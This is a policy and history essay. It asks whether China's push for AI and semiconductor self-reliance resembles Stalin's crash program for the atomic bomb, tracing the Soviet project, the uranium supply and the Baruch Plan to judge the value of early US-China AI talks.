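# China's drive for AI and semiconductor self-reliance compared with the Soviet determination to build the atomic bomb

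## What is being compared, and why does it bear on talks with China?

In August 1945 Joseph Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb as fast as possible, with priority for money, labour and materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. China has pursued leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) under a national plan since 2017. Its government also wants self-reliance, by which it means being able to make key technologies without inputs that a foreign government can cut off. It has pushed harder for this since the United States began restricting sales of advanced computer chips to Chinese buyers.

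The comparison bears on whether it is worth talking to a rival about a powerful technology before the technology is mature, or before the rival has it, if the rival will build it anyway. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of atomic diplomacy between 1944 and 1951, points out that merely discussing the bomb with Moscow risked giving away technical information and weakening whatever leverage the bomb gave Washington. A government that expects nothing in return for such risks has good reason to avoid early talks.

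### The futility argument

The case against early engagement with China, the futility argument, runs as follows:

1. Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered him.
2. Beijing is as committed to AI as Stalin was to the bomb.
3. So early talks with Beijing cannot achieve anything.

The claim about Stalin is well supported. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control, which in the 1940s meant placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) writes that Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have preserved the American lead, even for a short time.

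The claim about Beijing is harder to state precisely, because the bomb was a single weapon and AI is a whole field of technology with mostly civilian uses. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a rival's promise not to build is the only thing worth getting from talks.

In current debate, parts of the argument tend to appear separately. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is impossible, but she thinks there is a narrow opening. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from the 1946 atomic talks that agreements are hard to reach, especially with dictatorships, and that even able negotiators acting in good faith may fail. The post also suggests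 that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology, so it does not dismiss talks as useless.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the milder position that dialogue is useful but formal agreements are hazardous, because one party may leave a treaty and build while its former partners stay bound, or may stay in and cheat. That is a reason to worry about binding commitments, but not to refuse a meeting.

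### What talks can be for

Governments may hold talks about a dangerous technology to persuade a rival not to build it, to limit how much the rival builds, or to make what both sides build less dangerous.

In June 1946 the United States tried to persuade the Soviet Union to forgo the atomic bomb, with a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented at the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that threatened world security, and the United States would eventually hand over its bombs. The Soviet Union had no bombs yet, so accepting the plan meant agreeing never to have any.

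Limits let both sides keep the technology but cap it, as the later American and Soviet treaties on strategic arms did. A quota on atomic production had been proposed earlier. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1948 draft directive for Soviet delegates, who were to treat the quota as worthless unless it came with a ban on atomic weapons.

Risk talks are narrower still. They deal with shared dangers such as accidents, misuse, loss of control and misread incidents, and neither side has to give up the technology. In one result of this kind, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* recounts.

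Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the two governments use further talks to compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, including how best to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weak points. Each side would withhold the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data and its specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Singer rejects both a general détente in AI competition and any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its chip restrictions in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* likewise recommends reciprocal risk reduction as a practical starting point for great powers.

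The Soviet precedent bears most directly on attempts to persuade a state to give up a technology. In 1946 Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have left him without a bomb, and his refusal is good evidence about similar plans. The precedent also has some bearing on limits, because somebody has to check that both sides keep to them. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The events of 1946 provide much less evidence about risk talks, which the Baruch Plan did not propose. A state's refusal to give up a technology does not settle whether it would agree to limit the dangers.

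### What a bomb requires

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Only a few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain the necessary chain reaction. The two that matter for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, whose chemical and physical properties are so similar that separating the two is slow and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies this separation, called enrichment, as the main barrier to a uranium bomb. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more.

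Plutonium barely occurs in nature. A state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. The industrial chain is long. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists a uranium mine, a mill, a purification plant, a fuel-element factory, a reactor, a plant to produce the reactor's heavy water or pure graphite, and a reprocessing plant. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

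NTI's *Nuclear 101* calls getting enough of either material "the most significant technical hurdle" to a nuclear weapon. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Americans who planned for international control in 1946 concentrated on uranium because nobody can make a bomb without it, however much they know. Meanwhile, Washington was secretly trying to corner the world's supply of high-grade ore.

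### What a frontier model requires

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a very large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) identify computing power, data and algorithms as three technical inputs, and add the skilled people who combine them. They say that training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in a data centre that may cost several billion dollars to build.

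A foreign government has trouble withholding most of what a country needs to develop AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A government can refuse visas to researchers, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a democracy can go in controlling it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that officials can count, and whoever holds one can keep others from using it.

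These chips also come from very few firms. Sastry and colleagues put the American company Nvidia's share of the market in data-centre AI processors at over 90 percent. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of contract chipmaking at process nodes of 10 nanometres and below. (A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing; smaller numbers mean denser and usually more efficient chips.) TSMC in turn depends on EUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. These figures date from the early 2020s, but they explain why Washington chose to restrict chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid, or require a licence for, the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or firms. With so few suppliers, most of them in the United States or friendly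 countries, such rules can reach nearly the whole supply.

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium at some length. Enriching uranium and training AI models are both long, costly processes with peaceful and harmful uses, and both depend on an input that is difficult to produce. In one respect, chips look easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking have only one.

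The analogy also fails in ways that matter for policy. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the ore. A trained model is a file, and running it takes much less computing power than training it. Someone who obtains the weights therefore skips the expensive stage, while someone who obtains the drawings of a bomb still has to find the plutonium. Sastry and colleagues add that American chip controls give other countries a reason to become self-reliant by building a supply chain without American parts.

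### Dates in both cases

*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) restarted Soviet uranium research almost three years before *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) set up the crash program. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds both documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 1942 | The Soviet State Defence Committee tells the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium |
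| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; on 20 August Stalin signs his decree |
| June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan at the United Nations on the 14th; Andrei Gromyko answers with a Soviet one on the 19th |
| December 1946 | The UN Atomic Energy Commission backs Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
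| 2017 | China adopts its national AI plan |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva |
| Late 2024 | Xi and Biden agree to keep AI from having authority over nuclear launch |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump goes to Beijing to meet Xi, with AI on the agenda |
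| By September 2026 | The two governments say they will resume official AI talks after a two-year halt |

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 English-language studies that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

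Her main finding is that writers find the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ. Some borrow concepts from it. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, adapts mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish. In the AI version, the threat of attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure would deter any state from a bid for dominance. Other scholars look for mistakes to avoid. They most often cite the Baruch Plan, as evidence that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rival. Others point out that serious people considered very radical schemes in the 1940s, which makes it easier to discuss radical schemes now.

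The weaknesses she collects are considerable. AI is software, it changes fast, private companies dominate its development, and outsiders struggle to verify what anyone is doing with it. No event has produced agreement about its dangers the way Hiroshima did for the bomb. The scholars she reviews also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept it for possible rivalry in military uses. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) go further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that the nuclear frame raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

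Hatz's favourable verdict deserves slightly less weight because she selected only works that engage with a nuclear case and draw recommendations for AI from it. Writers who think the exercise misguided were therefore less likely to be included. She does discuss such critics, however, and claims only that a comparison can be instructive without supplying a template.

The futility argument relies on the outcome of the early atomic talks, and its most serious difficulty is one that Zaidi and Dafoe raise about their own work. The talks are a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and historians have written far less about the Soviet side than about the American. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise against relying on the outcome and prefer to study how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions.

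## How did Stalin turn a small wartime project into a crash program?

Until August 1945 the Soviet atomic project consisted of a few laboratories and perhaps a thousand people, and even its leaders had asked only for modest growth.

### A small wartime project

Soviet physicists realised early that a bomb might be possible. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Germany invaded in June 1941 before they could publish, and their work stopped.

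In July 1941 a British government committee called MAUD reported that Britain could build a uranium bomb in two to three years. John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" Soviet spies, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October. Nobody acted on it. The German army was driving towards the city, and a weapon that was years away could not help to stop it. According to Holloway, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the Cambridge spies' material seemed too good.

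*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), an official Russian account, is more favorable to Beria and says he treated the intelligence "with the utmost care". But the memorandum it cites, in which Beria told Stalin about foreign atomic research, dates from 6 October 1942, a year after the MAUD report arrived. By then Stalin had restarted uranium research. According to Holloway, information about German work had reached Stalin by another route, and the physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted an order for him to sign.

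On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed an order for a modest program of uranium research. The text is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, which mistakenly catalogues it as Ukrainian. The order required the Academy of Sciences to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was feasible. The Academy was to set up a special laboratory and separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments, while a factory in Kazan built a centrifuge for laboratory use.

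Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist who had been demagnetising ships to protect them from mines, took charge of the project in early 1943. He accepted reluctantly because he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. His starting resources included 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. In 1944 his Laboratory No. 2 employed 100 people, including support staff.

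Kurchatov knew how far behind he was because he was allowed to read the intelligence. In September 1944, after a month studying some 3,000 pages of new material, he complained to Beria that the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and uranium separation. That December the State Defence Committee, the small body through which Stalin ran the wartime state, transferred control of the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Beria.

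The project moved faster under Beria, Stalin's security chief, but stayed small. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov, the leading Soviet atomic scientist, asked Stalin to expand it and to add about 400 people to Kurchatov's laboratory. The war in Germany was over, and Soviet agents had been describing the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, for years. If Stalin had already been determined to have a bomb whatever it took, Beria and Kurchatov would hardly have asked for so little.

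### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the decree

The Americans tested their first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The NKGB's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), written to Beria on 10 July, cited agents' reports that the explosion was expected at about that date, with a force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The actual force was three to four times higher. The document's editors think Beria probably told Stalin about the expected test before Stalin left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, but they have no direct proof.

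At Potsdam, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, remembered only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. Three Soviet officials who were there later wrote that, after the exchange, Stalin talked about speeding up the Soviet project. He did not order this until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

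Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and believes the attack of 6 August came as a shock. The bomb was more destructive than Moscow had expected. Stalin moved his own attack on Japan forward by two days because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory and rights he had been promised at Yalta. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed decree GKO-9887.

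In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's translation, the decree created a Special Committee of nine men:

- Beria, as chairman
- Georgy Malenkov, a senior party official
- Nikolai Voznesensky, head of the state planning agency, Gosplan
- Boris Vannikov, commissar of munitions, who gave up that post to run the new atomic industry
- Avraami Zavenyagin, Mikhail Pervukhin and Vasily Makhnev, all administrators
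- Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, the only two scientists

Stalin gave the committee authority over everything from laboratory research to the production of a bomb, including uranium mining in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. A Technical Council, made up mostly of scientists, advised the committee. A new agency under the committee, the First Main Directorate, ran the institutes and factories.

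The financial clauses gave the project priority for resources. The committee decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and Gosplan had to enter those amounts in the budget under "special expenditures". The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No other organisation could interfere in its work, or even ask about it, without special permission from the State Defence Committee. Beria, who was responsible for building the weapon, also took control of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and so decided what the spies should look for.

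*The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, three Russians working on the release of the project's records, describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited. The committee answered directly to Stalin and met more than 140 times before the party leadership abolished it in June 1953, at the meeting where Beria was arrested. In late 1945 Kapitsa, a committee member, wrote to Stalin that Beria resembled a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score, and he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. He then withdrew from the committee.

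### Money, privileges and forced labour

On 25 January 1946 Stalin received Kurchatov for about an hour, and Kurchatov recorded the conversation in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin* (1946). Stalin told him that small-scale work was a waste of time and that he should proceed "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. He said that the scientists should live well and that, although the country was poor, the state could still give several thousand people dachas and cars. Someone at the meeting questioned whether Kapitsa, Ioffe and two other leading physicists were working for the good of the country.

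Later that year the government set up a weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet mapmakers removed Sarov from their maps. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) let builders start without an approved design or cost estimate and send in the bills afterwards. Staff received large pay supplements, and the scientists and managers got three meals a day while ordinary citizens still lived on ration cards.

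The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of the country. Even so, official figures for 1951 that Holloway cites show more than 600,000 people in the atomic project:

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Uranium prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
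| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | About 100,000 |

These numbers are from two years after the first test, when the atomic industry was already making more bombs and working on a hydrogen bomb. The workforce behind the first bomb was presumably smaller, but it probably also had far more miners and builders than scientists.

Many of the workers were forced to take part. The Interior Ministry, which ran the Gulag labour camps, handled construction at Sarov. The builders of the first plutonium reactor, in the Urals, included Gulag prisoners, soldiers and settlers, according to *The construction of the first industrial nuclear reactor for the plutonium production* (2010). According to CIA documents quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, about 60,000 convicts worked on the Urals complex, though other estimates go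 no higher than 40,000.

The mines of Eastern Europe also relied on prisoners. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* reports that nearly half of the 7,966 people employed at the Czechoslovak mines of Jáchymov in 1948 were German prisoners of war. Czechoslovak convicts began working there in 1949, and by January 1950 about two in five of these convicts were political prisoners. In East Germany, a health report by the Soviet mining company Wismut, cited in the ILO Encyclopaedia, recorded 1,281 fatal accidents in the second half of 1949.

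### The search for uranium

Uranium was the project's worst bottleneck. The first experimental reactor would need nearly 50 tons of it and the first production reactor about 150. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where to find that much. Their geologists had never searched for uranium systematically. They knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the deposit at Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, which was too small.

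The first relief came from Germany, where a Soviet mission went in May 1945 to see what remained of the German atomic project. Khariton, a member of the mission, and his colleague Isaak Kikoin found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from an area due to pass to Soviet occupation. The Soviet Union also recruited or took about 200 German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the plant that turned uranium into metal for the reactors.

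The Soviet Union needed mines to supply a weapons industry, though captured uranium could supply one experiment. On 23 November 1945 Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Jáchymov's uranium. Zeman thinks the treaty's drafters may have copied an American and British agreement with Belgium, which Soviet spies had probably seen. The treaty's title and main text did not mention uranium.

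The largest find was just across the border, on the German side of the Erzgebirge mountains. Soviet prospectors began searching there in September 1945, and miners brought out the first ore the following April. Output in 1946 was only 17.2 tonnes of uranium, according to the mining company Wismut's own history, but by 1950 or 1951 Wismut had around 200,000 employees. Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early Soviet project.

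All this defeated an American policy that is the closest precedent for today's attempt to keep advanced chips from China. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also chaired the Combined Development Trust, an American and British body that bought up uranium around the world. In a secret letter to the secretary of war, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), he estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of output from the nations then producing uranium. He considered Soviet ores far inferior and in all probability unusable unless the cost of production was "completely disregarded". Minutes published by the U.S. State Department also record a reassurance that mining such low-grade deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique.

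Groves had said his policy would fail under one condition, which Stalin met within weeks when he told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways. The policy was also weak because uranium turned out to be fairly common. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war, when it had few industrial uses beyond colouring. The shortage did slow the Soviet project considerably, as the historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, but it could not stop a government willing to mine poor ore with forced labour.

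### What spies could and could not supply

Espionage helped from the start of Kurchatov's work. In late 1942 officials showed him a translation of the MAUD report, and he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. He described the plutonium bomb in detail and told Moscow about properties of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no samples. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

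Spies could not supply uranium, pure graphite or factories. Kurchatov could not simply trust the information they sent, so Soviet scientists confirmed it with their own experiments and calculations before the test. Goncharov and colleagues insist that intelligence could not have replaced this work. Secrecy also created some duplication, because Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where his information came from. Some of them credited him with remarkable scientific intuition.

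Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and have an interest in crediting its scientists. But Holloway agrees that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen information, though more slowly. By bombing Hiroshima, the Americans had also revealed the most useful fact, that such a bomb would work.

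The first Soviet reactor, F-1, started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Kurchatov's team had assembled and taken apart four trial versions before building the working one from 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium. Beria came to see it and was unimpressed. He asked whether that was all and how he could be sure it was running.

Production took much longer than planned. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb in 1947. The government's resolution of June 1946 called for a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by that June. The project missed both deadlines. The production reactor in the Urals reached its design capacity only in June 1948, and problems later forced a shutdown. The enrichment plants yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951. On 29 August 1949, about 20 months late, the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb on a steel tower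 in the Kazakh steppe.

### American forecasts

The same test seemed early to officials in Washington. The forecasts below come from Gordin and from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), an article in the CIA's own journal.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When Moscow would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps in six years |
| Groves | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years |
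| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps in two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In about five years |
| American intelligence analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | In 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

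The CIA repeated its estimate five days before the explosion. An American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that he did not think they had been taken by surprise, since the error was only a few months. As Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, not every member accepted this. Hillenkoetter was measuring from the earliest date the agency had given for a Soviet test, while the date it considered most probable was off by almost four years.

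People with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Gordin traces this partly to Groves's knowledge of the uranium monopoly, which most outside forecasters lacked. CIA analysts made a similar mistake despite having better evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. Steury finds that they set the evidence aside because prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

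Gordin argues more broadly that Groves judged the Soviet economy by what it could do under normal conditions. Groves correctly foresaw obstacles such as the lack of uranium and ruined heavy industry, but he did not account for a ruler who could strip factories from occupied countries and divert resources from civilian needs without facing unrest.

### Why Stalin wanted the bomb

Russian official history puts fear first among Stalin's motives. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that after Hiroshima it was obvious to Soviet leaders that their country would probably be the next target. Holloway, by contrast, thinks Stalin did not expect an attack soon, because he could see that the United States was demobilising and tired of war. Stalin expected, in this account, another world war in 20 or 30 years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and he wanted the Soviet Union to be ready for it. That would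 explain why he also spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines. He came to see war as closer only during the Korean War, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

The evidence that prestige motivated Stalin is weaker. When Kurchatov appealed to Beria in 1944, he asked for an effort worthy of "our Great State", so he evidently thought national standing would matter to the leadership. A British diplomat in Moscow reported in 1945 that the Russians feared the bomb would cancel out their victory in the war, a fear partly about rank. But both statements come from other people, and Stalin's own recorded remarks are more about power than honour.

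The best-supported explanation for Stalin's urgency is bargaining power. According to Soviet memoirs of Potsdam, Stalin worried that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. Holloway identifies two aims in Stalin's policy after Hiroshima, to build a bomb quickly and, until he had one, to deny Washington any diplomatic advantage from its own. The second aim required him to appear indifferent to the bomb. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, and in private he accused Molotov of being too soft on the West. He reasoned that if the Americans found they could intimidate him, they would keep doing it. An American promise never to attack would have done little to ease this worry, because Stalin feared the pressure the Americans could apply with a nuclear monopoly even if they never dropped a bomb.

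## Would any American offer have stopped the Soviet bomb?

The first American proposal on atomic energy reached Stalin in December 1945, four months after he had ordered the crash program. The first proposal that would have required him to forgo a bomb came in June 1946. Most historians think, with good evidence, that he would have refused any such plan. That evidence is less useful for judging whether an earlier or franker approach could have slowed the arms race or reduced the mistrust between the two governments.

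### Proposals that stayed in the West

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Allied bomb project had progressed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to open talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists, including Ioffe and Kapitsa, and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace. He expected an arms race to follow.

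*Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of Bohr's wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement on controlling the new materials, any temporary advantage might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". His plan would have required a great deal of Moscow. By March 1945 he was calling for universal access to scientific information and international control over every major technical enterprise, military or industrial. In return, the Soviet Union would have shared in the industrial uses of atomic energy and gained some protection against secret bomb-building by others. Bohr was definite that the first step was to consult before anyone used the bomb, but, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, he gave no details of later stages, verification, or what should happen to existing plants and weapons.

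Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. But in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians".

Two senior American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, made a similar case that month to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They thought other countries could catch up within four years. They advised Washington to share its scientific knowledge with all countries, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and work towards inspection by an international organisation. Their proposal did not reach Moscow either.

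Stimson himself took up the cause a year later, shortly before he retired. On 11 September 1945, three weeks after Stalin's decree, his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended that the United States approach the Soviet government directly, after discussion with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one in war unless all of them agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations.

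These terms were easier on Moscow than anything Stalin was later offered. Work would have stopped in both countries at the same time, and Stalin would have gained a say over the use of American bombs. But the United States would have kept its bombs, under lock, and its knowledge of how to make more, while the Soviet Union had neither. The memorandum also did not mention inspectors, so neither government could have checked that the other had stopped.

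Stimson thought that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner by then. If the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Soviet distrust would grow and so would the effort to build a bomb. He admitted that his approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help Moscow get its bomb a little sooner. He had earlier discussed with Truman whether it was safe to share atomic secrets with a police state. By September he had concluded that demanding internal reform would cause enough resentment to make reform less likely.

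Truman's cabinet discussed the question on 21 September. Patterson fully backed Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Truman chose a different approach. On 15 November he issued a joint declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the three governments would share basic science but withhold industrial knowledge until safeguards existed. Stimson had considered a direct American proposal the most important part of his plan, and had predicted that the Soviet government would not take seriously a scheme from a group of nations.

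### The Moscow agreement

The Soviet government took the commission seriously enough to bargain over it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had first hoped the bomb would give him more leverage with the Soviet Union. When it did not, he became more interested in cooperation, and in December 1945 he took a version of Bush's plan to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. Bush wanted to exchange basic science first, then introduce inspections while gradually exchanging industrial information, and finally convert American bombs to peaceful uses.

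The order of the stages caused trouble at home. According to Time's *International Safety in a Package*, senators warned Byrnes before he left that he might release far too much information before real safeguards existed. He still omitted key passages on the stages from the draft he presented. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them.

According to the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), a copy of the final communiqué cabled to General Douglas MacArthur in Tokyo, the new commission was to make proposals for exchanging basic science, keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and providing inspection and other safeguards. It would work in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began.

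The agreement required no concessions from the Soviet Union and offered it only a place to negotiate. Molotov's main concern was who would control the commission. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) show him insisting, through most of a long discussion on 23 December, that it work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes replied that a body which could only make recommendations needed no such direction. The final text let the Council direct the commission on matters affecting security, which was close to what Molotov wanted. Stalin was therefore willing to discuss atomic energy while he built a bomb, as long as he had to concede nothing and could block the results.

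### The Baruch Plan

Washington still had no detailed plan. Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to prepare one. Acheson's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a government from cheating. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. Anyone else who ran such a plant would then be openly breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

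Baruch kept much of this but made it harsher. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its veto to protect them. He left the exact stages for negotiation. Taken together with the earlier report, his speech implied roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on a charter for the authority, and the United States discloses only what they need to understand the proposals.
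2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over the dangerous plants, and its inspectors get free access to every country.
4. Once the controls and penalties work, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and gives the authority its remaining knowledge.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the last step would come only when the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) had explicitly declined to set a date for ending American production and left that decision to the American government. Acheson's committee also estimated that the first disclosures could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb project by as much as a year, and counted this as a risk to the United States.

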